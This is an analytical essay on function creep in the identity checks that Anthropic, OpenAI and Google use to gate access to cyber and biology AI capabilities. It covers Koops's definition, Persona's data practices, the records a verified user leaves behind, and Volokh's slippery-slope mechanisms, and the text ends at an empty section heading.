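# Function creep in identity checks for access to frontier AI capabilities

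## What is function creep, and why is it feared in identity checks for AI?

Function creep is the gradual spread of a data system beyond the purpose for which people accepted it. Suppose a security researcher shows her passport to an AI company so that its model will help her analyze malware. The company says it only wants to confirm who she is. Months later, she learns that it has used the same record to work out that she lives in a country it does not serve, and has closed her account.

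The researcher is fictional, but the elements of her story are real. In *Identity verification on Claude*, a help page for users of its Claude models, Anthropic promises to use verification data "to confirm who you are and not for any other purposes". Further down, Anthropic lists reasons it may ban an account after verification, including being under 18 and having opened the account from an unsupported location. Anthropic does not say there whether the identity document is ever used as evidence for such a ban, so a user cannot tell whether confirming her identity is the whole purpose of the check or only its first step.

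Frontier models are the most capable AI models of their time. The companies that build them mostly run them on their own servers and sell access, so they can decide which customer gets which ability. Some of those abilities are dual-use, meaning they can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. For example, finding a flaw in a program is the first step towards both repairing it and breaking into it. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) calls cyber capabilities "inherently dual-use" and concludes that the risk depends on the user as well as on the model.

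Identity-gated access is a compromise between refusing every such request, which would fail defenders, and granting them all, which would help attackers. The company unlocks a capability only for people or organisations whose identity it has checked. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that some of OpenAI's security partners had already complained that earlier models sometimes turned down legitimate questions. OpenAI's programme, now called Daybreak, has several access tiers, including one named Red that is reserved for work such as developing exploits and penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system).

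Identity checks for AI come from banking, where "know your customer" (KYC) rules require an institution to establish who its clients are before serving them. Such a check leaves a verification record, which may hold the document image, a selfie, the result and the date. The company may also keep an activity log of the user's prompts and the model's answers. OpenAI has warned that its more permissive cyber models may come with limits on zero data retention, an arrangement under which it does not store what customers send. Customers who prove their identity to use these models may therefore lose the option of leaving no log. Once someone can link the log to the passport, the combined data can be used for many purposes besides deciding who may analyse malware.

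### What Koops's definition adds to "growth"

The law scholar Bert-Jaap Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, observed that hundreds of publications a year used the term to criticise technology, but nobody had written a paper about the concept itself. He defines function creep as a change in the "proper activity" of a system that processes data, when that change is "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable".

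The "proper activity" is what the system is supposed to do. *function creep*, a teaching page on digital ethics from Utrecht, gives the example of a hammer, whose function is to hit nails even if someone uses it to crush a skull. Data systems seldom have so clear a purpose. Anthropic promises to use the data only to confirm identity, but it also writes that verification serves its "legal and safety obligations", and it allows Persona, the vendor that runs the check, to use the data to improve its fraud prevention. Closing an account over its owner's location would be a new activity if the purpose were only to confirm identity, but if the purpose includes legal and safety obligations, it was part of the system from the start. Whoever writes the statement of purpose therefore has a good deal of control over what will later count as creep.

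"Transformative" means that the system has changed in kind. A check that passes five thousand security researchers instead of one thousand has grown, but it still does the same job. "Imperceptibly" means that people did not notice the change while it happened, usually because each step looked like a small continuation of the last. Arif Kornweitz gives an example in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, an essay for the AI Now Institute. A firm installs a system to control who may enter its grounds, and later uses it to track attendance, or to detect whether workers wear face masks and keep their distance. The system registers who is on site at every stage, but its purpose has changed from controlling entry to supervising staff, and no one may have discussed whether the firm should supervise them that way.

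"Contestable" follows from the other two words, as "therewith" indicates. If operators present a change in kind as more of the same, nobody has yet made the case for the change, and the people affected can fairly ask for one. The change may still turn out to be good. Koops separates creep from innovation on the same grounds. Both bring new functions, but in creep those responsible have not sufficiently acknowledged that the new function is a transformation and needs discussion.

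For this reason, Koops treats the term as a way of arguing as well as describing. Koops lists slowness, stealth and uncanniness among the word's unpleasant overtones. A critic who uses it is claiming a break where the operator sees continuity, and is demanding a debate. The critic therefore has to support the charge by showing what the original purpose was, what changed, and that nobody openly acknowledged the change.

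The definition leaves a gap. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026), which paraphrases Koops's concept as expansion "without an explicit decision", argues that a system can also change direction while its overall role stays the same. Someone looking only for new functions would miss an access programme that opened as a service to defenders and slowly put more of its effort into watching them, using functions it had from the start.

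### Kornweitz's objection

Kornweitz thinks the term "function creep" is misleading. He argues that developers build algorithmic systems to be repurposed, and that the ability to take on new functions is a core feature of these systems. He calls creep their "modus operandi". In his view, calling each new use "creep" treats a routine event as an anomaly, and gives designers too much credit by implying that they had the system under control until something went wrong.

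Kornweitz adds that even the prospect of a new use can do harm. The United Nations World Food Programme stores aid recipients' biometric data in a database. When it announced a partnership with Palantir, a data analytics firm with ties to US intelligence, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the Assad government would think they were supplying data to American agencies. The World Food Programme said Palantir had no access to the recipients' data, but the danger to the workers came from what others believed the system could do. Kornweitz also points out that repurposing can help the people whose data is used. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reanalysed a medical risk score in a way its designers had not intended and showed that it rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients.

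The software behind the AI checks fits his description fairly well. Gioino (2026) reported in *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software* that in February 2026 researchers found some 2,500 files of Persona's front-end code (the part that runs in a user's browser) on the open internet and counted 269 distinct verification checks in it. These included screening people for "adverse media" on subjects such as terrorism and espionage. Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, replied that the checks are options and that no client necessarily needs all of them. That is a fair answer about present use, but it also means that a client who wants another check may only have to switch it on.

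Still, a list of available options does not show which ones clients chose. One of the researchers, celeste, published an email exchange with Song in *the watchers, pt. 2* (2026). Song wrote that the screening service Persona runs for OpenAI compares only name, birthdate and country with public sanctions and warning lists, and contains no code for biometrics. celeste found this plausible but could not check it from outside.

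Kornweitz's argument gives a strong reason to expect pressure towards reuse, but it does not show how often that pressure leads to reuse. It also does not really refute Koops, whose definition does not require creep to be rare, since an ordinary change can still go unacknowledged.

### Six kinds of expansion

"Expansion" is too loose a word for comparing one system with another, since a system can spread in one respect and stay fixed in the rest. It can grow in six ways:

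- More people covered: in February 2026 Discord, a chat platform, announced teen-safety settings as the default for all accounts, with an age check for anyone wanting more features.
- More uses: banks' customer checks have moved from verifying identity to predicting suspicious activity, as *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025) describes.
- More data: Persona's standard watchlist product, which OpenAI does not use, can add a comparison of faces to the match on name and birthdate if the client opts in.
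- More recipients: US government bodies buy records of people's movements and communications from commercial data brokers, as Just Security notes.
- Longer retention: a vendor that used to delete an identity document at once begins to keep it for seven days. (Discord's notices have mentioned both periods.)
- Heavier consequences: a failed check that used to withhold one feature now costs the user the whole account.

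Some kinds of function creep are more visible than others. A user will notice when a company asks for a selfie as well as a passport, but unless someone tells her, she won't know that it now keeps the passport image for longer or that another department can open it.

### Openly decided extension

None of the six is wrong in itself. In April 2026, OpenAI expanded its cyber programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams, and added tiers that require further authentication. It made this decision openly and published its reasons, so anyone could judge the extension on its merits and object to it.

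How open a decision must be is harder to settle. According to *function creep*, operators should make a proposed new function visible, submit it to evaluation, ideally by an independent party and through democratic deliberation, and assess its risks as carefully as those of the original system. A company's blog post falls well short of this standard. Koops, in the passage that Kornweitz quotes, asks less of operators. He wants them to review their systems regularly and, where creep has occurred, either argue why the change fits what the system is supposed to do or take measures to make it more acceptable.

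A side effect can be foreseen without being openly decided on. *Function creep and privacy*, a publication from the Dutch justice ministry's research centre, defines creep as either adding new functions to a system or linking systems built for different purposes. It notes that the side effects can be foreseen: the security measures that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001 plainly reduced citizens' privacy, and governments accepted this for the sake of a supposedly higher interest.

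Even a public proposal can hide a change in kind behind its wording. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends KYC checks for anyone who wants large amounts of computing power, with logs of all use tied to each user's identity and penalties that could rise from fines to criminal prosecution. It calls this "a natural extension" of KYC's success in finance. The proposal is published and open to criticism, so it is not function creep. But a bank checking a depositor is quite different from a cloud provider logging everything a developer computes, and the phrase "natural extension" obscures that difference.

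The most difficult cases are the ones where every step was public. A company can announce ten sensible changes over five years, and the result is still function creep if nobody ever decided to build the system they add up to.

### What people stand to lose

The earliest harm is exclusion, because it happens when people first try to get access. Anthropic asks for a physical government-issued photo ID, may ask for a live selfie, and does not accept digital IDs. *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), a study of blind and low-vision people's experience with government identity checks, describes one participant who needed an AI tool to check whether he had photographed his ID correctly. Screening can also flag people wrongly. Song told celeste that more than 99% of hits against watchlists and lists of politically exposed persons are false, and in finance a person with a false hit cannot open an account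 until someone resolves it. The damage is limited when such a check guards one specialised tool, but it grows with every further service that relies on the same check.

A breach exposes the data a system has stored. Gioino reports that in 2025 hackers obtained the government IDs of more than 70,000 Discord users who had complied with its age checks. Discord blamed a contractor, 5CA, and said that the breach affected only people who had dealt with its support or safety teams. The Persona episode of February 2026 was different. Harris (2026), writing as Persona's director of security in *Post-incident review*, stated that the exposed files were browser code and that no customer data leaked.

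Self-censorship is harder to detect. A researcher who knows that her questions about malware are stored with her passport may decide not to ask some of them, including questions that would have helped her defend a hospital's network. She may do this even if she has never been punished and the company has never misused any data, simply because she cannot rule out a later use.

The last harm is that the record may be used against the person who enrolled. Anthropic says it shares verification data only with Persona, except where valid legal process requires otherwise. After the Persona files appeared, the most widespread rumour was that OpenAI users' data went to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit. Song denied this in writing, telling celeste that no data Persona processes for OpenAI goes there and that only financial institutions with their own filing credentials use that function.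 No public evidence in the exchange contradicts him. But the rumour spread because users could not see which of Persona's many functions applied to them, much as the aid workers in Syria had no way to prove what Palantir could not see.

Much of this fear rests on analogy with general-purpose systems, such as national identity registers, that were later used for purposes their founders had not announced. A check that gives a few thousand specialists access to AI capabilities for vulnerability research starts out far narrower. Kornweitz's view suggests that checks tied to one capability will tend to spread as well. Bøge and Lauritsen, in *Reassembling surveillance creep*, warn against assuming that surveillance technology spreads by a logic of its own, and cite research that explains creep partly by the creativity of the people who use the systems. On that account, whether a check spreads depends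 on who can access the records, what they would gain from a new use, and what obstacles they face.

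## How do the AI identity checks work, and what records do they leave?

Individuals who want fewer refusals on security work can apply to Anthropic or OpenAI, and both ask for a government ID. Google admits only organisations. Every programme requires applicants to establish more than their identity, and the other records that build up around the check can reveal far more about a person than a passport does.

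### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's help page for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*, describes three access tiers. The tiers progressively relax the cyber safeguards on Claude models but do not change safeguards in other fields, such as biology.

| Tier | Work it unlocks | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking and ranking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit, but an individual's access covers only that person | Two days |
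| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, simulated attacks, exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Applicants for Defense Access verify their identity, describe their security work and accept the terms. Organisations also attest that their staff sign in with more than a password and replace API keys (the credentials that programs use to reach the model) at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, the sign-in method must also resist phishing, and Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived keys.

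The amount of professional proof required for Red Team Access depends on the applicant. An established testing firm needs one credential in its own name, such as a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. A small firm without such a credential needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a redacted report, contract or client reference from the past year. A company's in-house team must document the company's security programme, name the team's leader and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. All applicants must attest that they run background checks on staff. Anthropic doesn't ask for the results, so the employer keeps those files.

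Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access "in depth in collaboration with the US government". It does not name the agency on the help page or explain how much of an application that agency sees.

The programme requires participants to accept data retention, which Anthropic says it needs to monitor for misuse. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives a default retention period of 30 days for the Mythos models, the company's most capable in cybersecurity and biology. Eligible customers who already have a zero-retention arrangement can keep it for now, and Anthropic plans a service that will let some organisations store the data themselves. By default, people must also be able to review what the programme's automated monitoring flags. Amazon's cloud service Bedrock does not yet support this review, so only organisations with a retention exemption can use the programme there.

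### OpenAI's Blue and Red

OpenAI's Daybreak has two tiers. Blue reduces several general-purpose models' refusals of defensive work, such as analysing malware and testing patches, and is open to individuals and organisations. Red also gives access to models built for cybersecurity. Only organisations can apply for Red, although OpenAI acknowledges that some individuals have access as an exception. One of the cybersecurity models, GPT-6 Cyber, requires further approval.

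An individual has to secure her account before OpenAI will check her ID. She needs a paid plan and must turn on the Advanced Account Security setting, which disables passwords and sign-in codes sent by email or text. She also needs at least one physical security key, a small device holding a sign-in credential that nobody can copy off it. When she registers the key, it sends signed information about its model, which OpenAI uses to confirm that the key qualifies. A credential saved on her phone or in a password manager does not meet the requirement.

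She can start the identity check only after that. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, Persona conducts the check, which consists of a government ID, KYC checks and "additional trust signals such as device health". The article distinguishes the ID check, which connects a real person to the account, from the hardware key, which stops anyone else from using the account afterwards.

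Passing both does not guarantee access. OpenAI also weighs the risk, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". If it turns her down, its support staff can neither override the decision nor explain the checks behind it. After a technical fault in its verification process, OpenAI removed access from some individual Blue members and asked them to apply again, without promising to readmit them. It has apologised for the fault.

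### Google and the biology programmes

Google's equivalent is the Fairwind Program. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) announced it in September with more than 650 partners, giving priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and major technology platforms. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes background checks on the applicant organisation, covering its security history and record of ethical operations, but no ID check on the employees who will use the models. The organisation must authenticate each user, allow only its own security teams to use the models and track what they do. Google's design therefore also produces a record of who did what, which the employer has to keep.

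Biology access mostly works the same way. In OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, the person filling in the form must have a "verifiable identity" and the authority to act for an organisation, though OpenAI does not specify a passport or selfie. The contract focuses more on the institution. Under it, the customer attests to controls against insider misuse, including a named person who oversees access, and agrees to report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, access to GPT-Rosalind, the company's model for life scientists, goes to approved users at approved organisations, with a separate route for academic labs at US universities. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes an older scheme that admits select institutions based partly on their biosafety and security controls.

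Anthropic developed its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government. R&D World reported that it was open by invitation to selected US organisations, and Anthropic now tells life scientists they can apply.

A personal ID check thus matters most when no institution vouches for the user. But even when a company applies to Anthropic, the employee who submits the form must show Anthropic her own photo ID and may also have to take a selfie.

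### From passport to approval

An independent bug-bounty hunter, for example, earns rewards for reporting flaws in companies' software. If she works for herself and within the bounty's rules, Anthropic counts this as internal use, so Defense Access is enough. She signs in to the Verification Portal from a paid account and applies as an individual. She describes her work and how she will use Claude, and she can add links, such as her public bounty profile, to speed up the review. Anthropic advises applicants to make sure the name on their evidence matches the person it is verifying, so a hunter who works under a pseudonym may have to connect it to her legal name.

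Next, she photographs her physical passport or licence with her phone, because Anthropic rejects scans and photocopies. She may then have to take a live selfie. Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* quotes the list of what Anthropic may collect, which varies with the method. It can include a picture of the document and the details printed there, such as the holder's birth date and ID number. It can also include a selfie or video, "facial geometry templates" and the outcome of the check. A facial geometry template is a set of measurements that software derives from a picture of a face to compare the person holding the phone with the portrait on the document.

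Persona collects and holds the ID and the selfie. Anthropic is the data controller, meaning that it sets the rules for how the data is used and how long Persona keeps it. Anthropic says it does not copy or store the images, but its staff can open the records through Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal. The promise that the images are "not on Anthropic's systems" therefore covers storage but not access. Persona likewise says that the business requesting the check decides how long the ID is kept and can see the documents. The person being checked may ask either company to delete their data, but records kept for legal or regulatory reasons may have to stay.

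Persona may not be the only vendor involved. An earlier version of Anthropic's help page named only Persona, but the current version refers to "fraud prevention partners" and does not name any besides Persona.

OpenAI's customers have also noticed the difference between holding ID records and being able to see them. In *We need to talk about org verification*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum about an older check for organisations, a user pointed to technical documentation showing that Persona's clients can retrieve a person's government ID record with a simple software request. The post does not show that OpenAI does so.

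Once the check succeeds, Anthropic has to attach the result to an account. *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an Anthropic approval email sent in September, before the programme had tiers, includes a reference number and the approved account's organisation ID. It limits the access to the uses the applicant described. It also says that Anthropic will carry out "ongoing monitoring" and may revoke or narrow the access if activity falls outside those uses.

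### How long the data lasts

Anthropic has not published a retention period for the identity data. CyberInsider reports that Anthropic's policy promises to keep personal data only as long as reasonably necessary, and sets no period for identity documents, selfies, videos or face templates. OpenAI's help pages for Daybreak don't give a retention period for the ID check either.

Song (2026) reports in *An independent code review of Persona's data practices* that the security firm Trail of Bits found a three-year limit in Persona's code on how long biometric data can be kept. Clients can choose a shorter period, and Persona advises them to delete the data immediately unless regulations require otherwise. Song's summary is confusing, though, because it also says that the reviewers found no evidence that Persona retains biometric data as European law defines it.

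In the more specific consent text quoted in the forum post, Persona undertakes to destroy face-scan data when the verification is complete or "within three years of your last interaction with Persona", as the client instructs. Because the three years run from the last interaction, using Persona on other services might restart that period, though the text does not make this clear. The forum user's conclusion that the ID itself is "presumably saved indefinitely" is a guess, but Song does not mention a comparable limit for document images.

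Sometimes a rule can be enforced only by keeping a record that no policy mentions. Biometric Update reported that, in OpenAI's check for organisations, each ID can verify only one organisation within 90 days. To enforce this, OpenAI or Persona must keep some record of the ID for at least 90 days, even if it is only a scrambled version of the number.

### What Persona screens for

Persona's software can do more than confirm that a passport is genuine and belongs to the person holding it. Malwarebytes' *Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say* and Gioino reported that the code found in February 2026 could run facial recognition against watchlists. Gioino adds that the code screened people against lists of "politically exposed persons", a banking term for people in or close to public office.

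After Song emailed denials to celeste, Trail of Bits spent three engineering weeks reviewing the source code. According to Song, the reviewers found no evidence that the watchlist service does more than compare name, birth date, country and address with publicly available sources. They found no biometric processing in it, no backdoor for law enforcement, and no flow of face data to financial or police databases in the systems they reviewed.

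This is much better evidence than a denial by email, but Song concedes that a company determined to hide something could do so without it showing up in the code, and the reviewers saw no customer data. The finding on watchlists is also hard to reconcile with Song's earlier statement that Persona's standard watchlist product can compare faces if a client asks for it. The reviewers may have examined only the simpler service that OpenAI uses, but this is not clear from the summary.

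Persona's capabilities are now fairly well documented, but its clients' settings remain mostly undisclosed. Each client chooses its own checks, so the bug-bounty hunter could not learn which ones applied to her even from a perfect review of Persona's code. Biometric Update confirms that OpenAI has used Persona to screen users against sanctions lists, but OpenAI does not otherwise itemise the "KYC checks" in Daybreak. Anthropic says it asks for the minimum information needed to verify identity, but a name and a birth date are also enough to search a watchlist, and Anthropic does not state whether anyone runs that search.

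### What the hunter leaves behind

If Anthropic approves the hunter and she starts work, the following records exist. "No period given" means that Anthropic's pages on verification and the programme give no fixed period.

| Record | Who holds it | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Image of the ID, with its number and her date of birth | Persona; Anthropic can view it | No period given |
| Selfie or video, if requested | Persona; Anthropic can view it | No period given |
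| Face template, if the method uses one | Holder not stated, presumably Persona | No period given; Persona's limit is three years |
| Result of the check | Persona and Anthropic | No period given |
| Application: description of her work, links, accepted terms | Anthropic | No period given |
| Approval, with the ID of the account | Anthropic | No period given |
| Billing details for the paid plan | Anthropic or its payment processor | No period given |
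| Prompts and answers | Anthropic | 30 days by default for Mythos models; no period given for others |
| Safety flags and any notes from human review | Anthropic | No period given |

Most of these records are unremarkable on their own, but together they would identify the person behind a bug bounty profile and show whose software she is examining this week. They could also expose flaws she has found but not yet reported. That information is valuable to an attacker until the flaws are fixed, and a thief who also had her name and address would know whom to pressure for more.

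The joined record could also mislead. Code that exploits a flaw looks the same whether or not the software's owner invited the test. The bounty rules that gave her permission may never appear in her prompts, so an outsider reading the log could mistake authorised work for a crime.

The programme requires Anthropic to link some records. To tell whether an approved user has strayed from her approved uses, Anthropic has to compare what she does with what she wrote in her application, and the account ID connects the two. This comparison does not require her passport image or her face. Anthropic does not say whether the staff who review safety flags can also open identity records, so it is unclear how separate identity and usage data are in practice.

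### The case for checking identity, and the reply

Supporters of these programmes call the underlying strategy "differential access", in which developers shape who gets a powerful AI capability so that defenders gain more from it than attackers do. They argue that if developers refused everyone, defenders who obey the rules would certainly lose the capability, while attackers might still get something close to it by using openly available models, stealing a better model or building their own.

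Supporters therefore want access to depend on how dangerous the capability is, and on how competent and important the defender is. They would spread low-risk tools as widely as possible and reserve the most dangerous for a few closely supervised users. For capabilities in between, they would use KYC checks and fine-grained controls on what each user can do. Supporters accept that such a system is complicated to run and may slow adoption among the people it is supposed to help.

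The companies also argue, on practical grounds, that when a request doesn't reveal the user's intent, they have to look at the person making it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code", a request that would be worded the same way whether the user meant to repair the code or exploit it. Better filters might eventually help, but Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing*, an update on its early-access scheme for selected defenders, that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough to prevent misuse of such a model's cyber abilities.

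An ID establishes a person's name and age, but not what they plan to do with an exploit. A qualified tester can turn to crime, and a criminal can pay someone with a clean record to apply. The check can still make misbehaviour harder and riskier. A banned user can't return simply by registering a new email address, and anyone who knows that the company has their real name has more to lose. This probably deters an amateur within reach of the police much more than a state-backed group that can supply real documents for its recruits.

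Another objection concerns power. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes selective access as a new centre of power, in which AI companies help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. The bug-bounty hunter, however skilled, can't apply for Red Team Access at Anthropic or Daybreak Red at OpenAI without an organisation.

I find the reply about intent convincing, and the programmes' own rules largely concede it.

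Both companies ask for evidence of the applicant's work and restrict what approved users may do, and Anthropic continues to monitor them after approval. They need these measures because identity is a poor guide to intent. The less a company can infer from a passport, the more it has to learn about a person's work, employer and prompts before trusting them with the capability, which adds to the records it holds.

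## Why would a check built for one purpose acquire others, and why might it not?

An identity check built for one purpose might acquire others for several reasons. The simplest is that gathering the records costs money, but using them for a second purpose costs little.

The legal scholar Eugene Volokh describes many such reasons in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003). He uses the term "slippery slope" for any situation in which decision A, which you might find appealing, materially raises the chance that other people will take decision B, which you oppose. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, an article on slippery slope arguments, likewise takes "tends to lead to" to mean that one step makes the next more likely, though the next step may never happen. A slippery slope need not involve function creep, because B may come about through an open vote after a full debate.

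Volokh wrote about voters, legislators and judges, and said of administrators and executives only that much of his analysis might apply to them. His argument about costs applies easily to companies, since they routinely weigh costs. His arguments about public attitudes and voting blocs apply only where users, regulators or legislators can influence the decision.

### The second use costs less than the first

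Volokh's example is a plan to put video cameras on street lamps. Suppose that 20% of voters want no cameras, 20% want plain cameras, whose tapes the police soon reuse, and 60% want cameras with face recognition and a permanent archive. Suppose also that 30% of those who want either kind of camera would vote no because of the price. A proposal for the full system then gets 42% and fails, while one for plain cameras gets 56%, which Volokh assumes is enough. Once the cameras are up, the objection about price disappears, and 60% vote to add face recognition and the archive. People who voted for plain cameras and wanted nothing more have helped bring about the result they most opposed, although nobody has changed their mind about privacy.

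The same arithmetic applies when no voters are involved. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company pays $2 million to build an identity check and $0.1 million for each use it adds later. It is considering a new use that would be worth $0.5 million, catching people who open several accounts to collect free credits.

| What the company does | Value of the new use ($m) | Cost ($m) | Result ($m) |
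|---|---|---|---|
| Builds a check for this use alone | 0.5 | 2.0 | −1.5 |
| Adds the use to an existing check | 0.5 | 0.1 | +0.4 |
| Adds it after deleting the old records, and pays 0.6 to collect them again | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| Adds it despite a legal ban, with a 10% chance of a fine of 5.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| Adds it despite the same ban, with a 2% chance of the fine | 0.5 | 0.2 | +0.3 |

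Once the check exists, a new use has to be worth more than $0.1 million, rather than $2 million, to justify adding it. Ideas that no manager would have proposed as separate projects become sensible small additions. The company also can't recover the $2 million by closing the check, so a few minor uses may be enough to keep it running after its original purpose has lapsed.

Deleting the old records changes the result only for uses that depend on them. If the company wants to screen only new applicants, it still pays $0.1 million, because the software and vendor contract are already in place. The effect of a ban depends on detection and enforcement. With a fine of $5 million, the company loses money by breaking the rule only if the chance of having to pay the fine exceeds 8%. A legislature that wants the new use can also repeal the ban.

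Another obstacle Volokh mentions is making the second step expensive on purpose, for example by buying cameras that don't work with face recognition software. In the illustration, this would mean designing the check so that a new use costs more than $0.5 million to add. He also argues that a firm legal barrier to B can make people more willing to accept A. By the same reasoning, a company that can't legally reuse an ID may find it easier to persuade customers to show one.

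The company's calculation leaves out the cost to its users. Even if the new use exposed them to $1 million worth of extra risk from a breach, the company would still profit from adding it, unless the law or lost sales made it bear some of that cost.

### Rules that people evade

An existing rule can create demand for a stricter one. Volokh imagines a country where marijuana is legal. Half the voters would support a strictly enforced ban, too few to pass it, but 60% would support a ban with light enforcement. Once the lightly enforced ban passes and people flout it, some voters who had opposed any ban decide that contempt for the law is worse than the ban, and support for strict enforcement rises to 60%.

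Managers may react the same way to an identity check if approved users lend or sell their accounts. Even a manager who never much wanted the check may prefer a strict one to one that anybody can get around, and may ask for repeated selfies or closer monitoring. This happens only if the people in charge are bothered more by evasion than by the burden of a stricter check. If they think the check was pointless, they may drop it.

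An intermediate position may also fail because a nuanced rule takes effort to apply and produces errors, as Volokh notes in *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes*, a blog version of part of the article published on The Volokh Conspiracy. A company that gates only exploit development has to decide case by case what counts as exploit development. Checking everyone's identity at sign-up would avoid those decisions, but so would checking nobody's.

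### How people come to accept more

Laws and established practices influence what people think is right. Few people have time to study police surveillance, so many assume that if the law allows a practice, somebody competent has probably judged it acceptable. Volokh's example is the pen register, a device that records the numbers a person dials. The US Supreme Court had held that police could use one without a warrant. When officials later proposed tracking internet use, most people on both sides argued about whether this resembled a pen register, and hardly anyone asked whether pen registers were acceptable.

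Volokh expects this effect to be strongest where many people have no firm view, are pragmatists rather than ideologues, and trust the institution that made the rule, and where the subject seems to need expert judgement. He calls these conjectures unproven but plausible. Identity checks for AI meet some of these conditions better than others. Few people can judge for themselves how dangerous a model's hacking ability is, and many have probably never considered whether a software company should see their passport. But a company's terms of service carry less authority than a court ruling, and some of Anthropic's users objected to its checks from the start.

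It also matters how people remember the reason for the first check. Drivers may take red-light cameras to mean that the state is allowed to photograph people who break traffic laws, or that it is allowed to record anything in public. Similarly, a check on exploit developers could be taken to mean that companies are allowed to identify people who want a dangerous tool, or, much more broadly, people who want to use AI. As people forget the original debate, advocates of a new check can cite whichever principle suits them.

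A check can also spread without anyone changing their mind about it. Volokh argues that people sensibly ignore small changes because they have limited time, and that journalists lose interest by the sixth or seventh successive step. Voters who notice a small change often defer to institutions they trust, and may keep quiet for fear of seeming extreme. This helps any small change that has committed supporters or the backing of respected institutions, not just expansions, so a privacy group that cares more than its opponents could use the same inattention to narrow a system bit by bit.

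Users can easily ignore an updated help page. If a company adds one sentence about a new use of verification data, a user would have to compare the old and new versions to notice, and then decide whether one sentence was worth complaining about.

### New supporters and missing objectors

The first step can also change who helps decide the next one. Volokh notes that a legislature that creates a new agency also creates employees and beneficiaries with an interest in its growth. An identity check similarly creates a vendor that earns more from more checks and a compliance team that has to justify its budget. Approved users may come to value a credential that competitors lack. These groups have influence only if the people deciding listen to them, and some may prefer a narrow scheme because, like a penetration tester seeking clients, they gain little from a credential that everybody has.

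The departure of objectors may matter more. Volokh imagines a town where half the residents own guns. Owners oppose a handgun ban by 80% to 20%, and everyone else supports it by 75% to 25%, so the town opposes it by 52.5% to 47.5%. The town then makes guns harder to buy, and over the years the share of owners falls to 40%. The ban now has 53% support, although opinion within each group has not changed. An identity check could have the same effect on a company's customers. Those who refuse to show a passport leave, and if the company later surveys the rest about a wider check, it will hear fewer objections.

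### Threshold drift

All the mechanisms so far require someone to make a decision. A check can also reach more people through threshold drift, in which circumstances change while the rule stays the same. Inflation, for example, has pushed more cash transactions over the fixed dollar amount at which US banks must report them. In AI, technical progress causes the drift.

Some laws single out AI models by the number of calculations used to train them, measured in floating point operations (FLOP). The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties above 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework used a threshold of 10²⁶. In February 2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* reported that no known model had crossed 10²⁶ FLOP. The research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 became the first to do so that same month.

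*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models would exceed such fixed thresholds. It projects growth in total computing power for AI and divides it among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. As of April 2025, about 30 public models exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP. The median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306. For 10²⁶ FLOP, the count rises from 2 to a median of 81 over the same period. The paper also considers a moving threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. The number of new models it covers stays fairly steady, at a median of 14 to 16 a year.

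These numbers describe models, but they relate to identity checks on people through the models' capabilities. OpenAI grades dangerous capabilities under its Preparedness Framework, and a grade of High triggers additional safeguards. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), its models' score on a hacking exercise rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, and OpenAI began planning as though each new model could reach High.

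OpenAI's High grade for cybersecurity has stayed the same, but increasingly ordinary models have reached it. OpenAI first applied the grade's safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex, a specialised coding model, although it lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published in March, describes the first general-purpose model with those safeguards. By May, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), they also covered a model from the Instant line, which gives quick answers to everyday questions.

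A High grade brings safeguards but does not in itself require users to show an ID. How many people apply for verification depends on how often those safeguards block legitimate work. OpenAI can also change the grade at which it checks identity. It has since announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, the grade above High, in a newer model. It could reserve identity checks for that grade and relax them for lower ones.

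Whether the capability threshold for an identity check should change over time depends on what makes the capability dangerous. If a model that writes working exploits will do as much damage in 2028 as in 2026, the threshold should stay fixed, and wider coverage only means that the rule is working. If defenders adapt, or if everyone can get the same ability elsewhere, the threshold should move. Wider coverage becomes function creep when a check that people accepted for a few specialists becomes a condition of ordinary programming without anyone openly deciding that it should.

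### Doubts about ratchets

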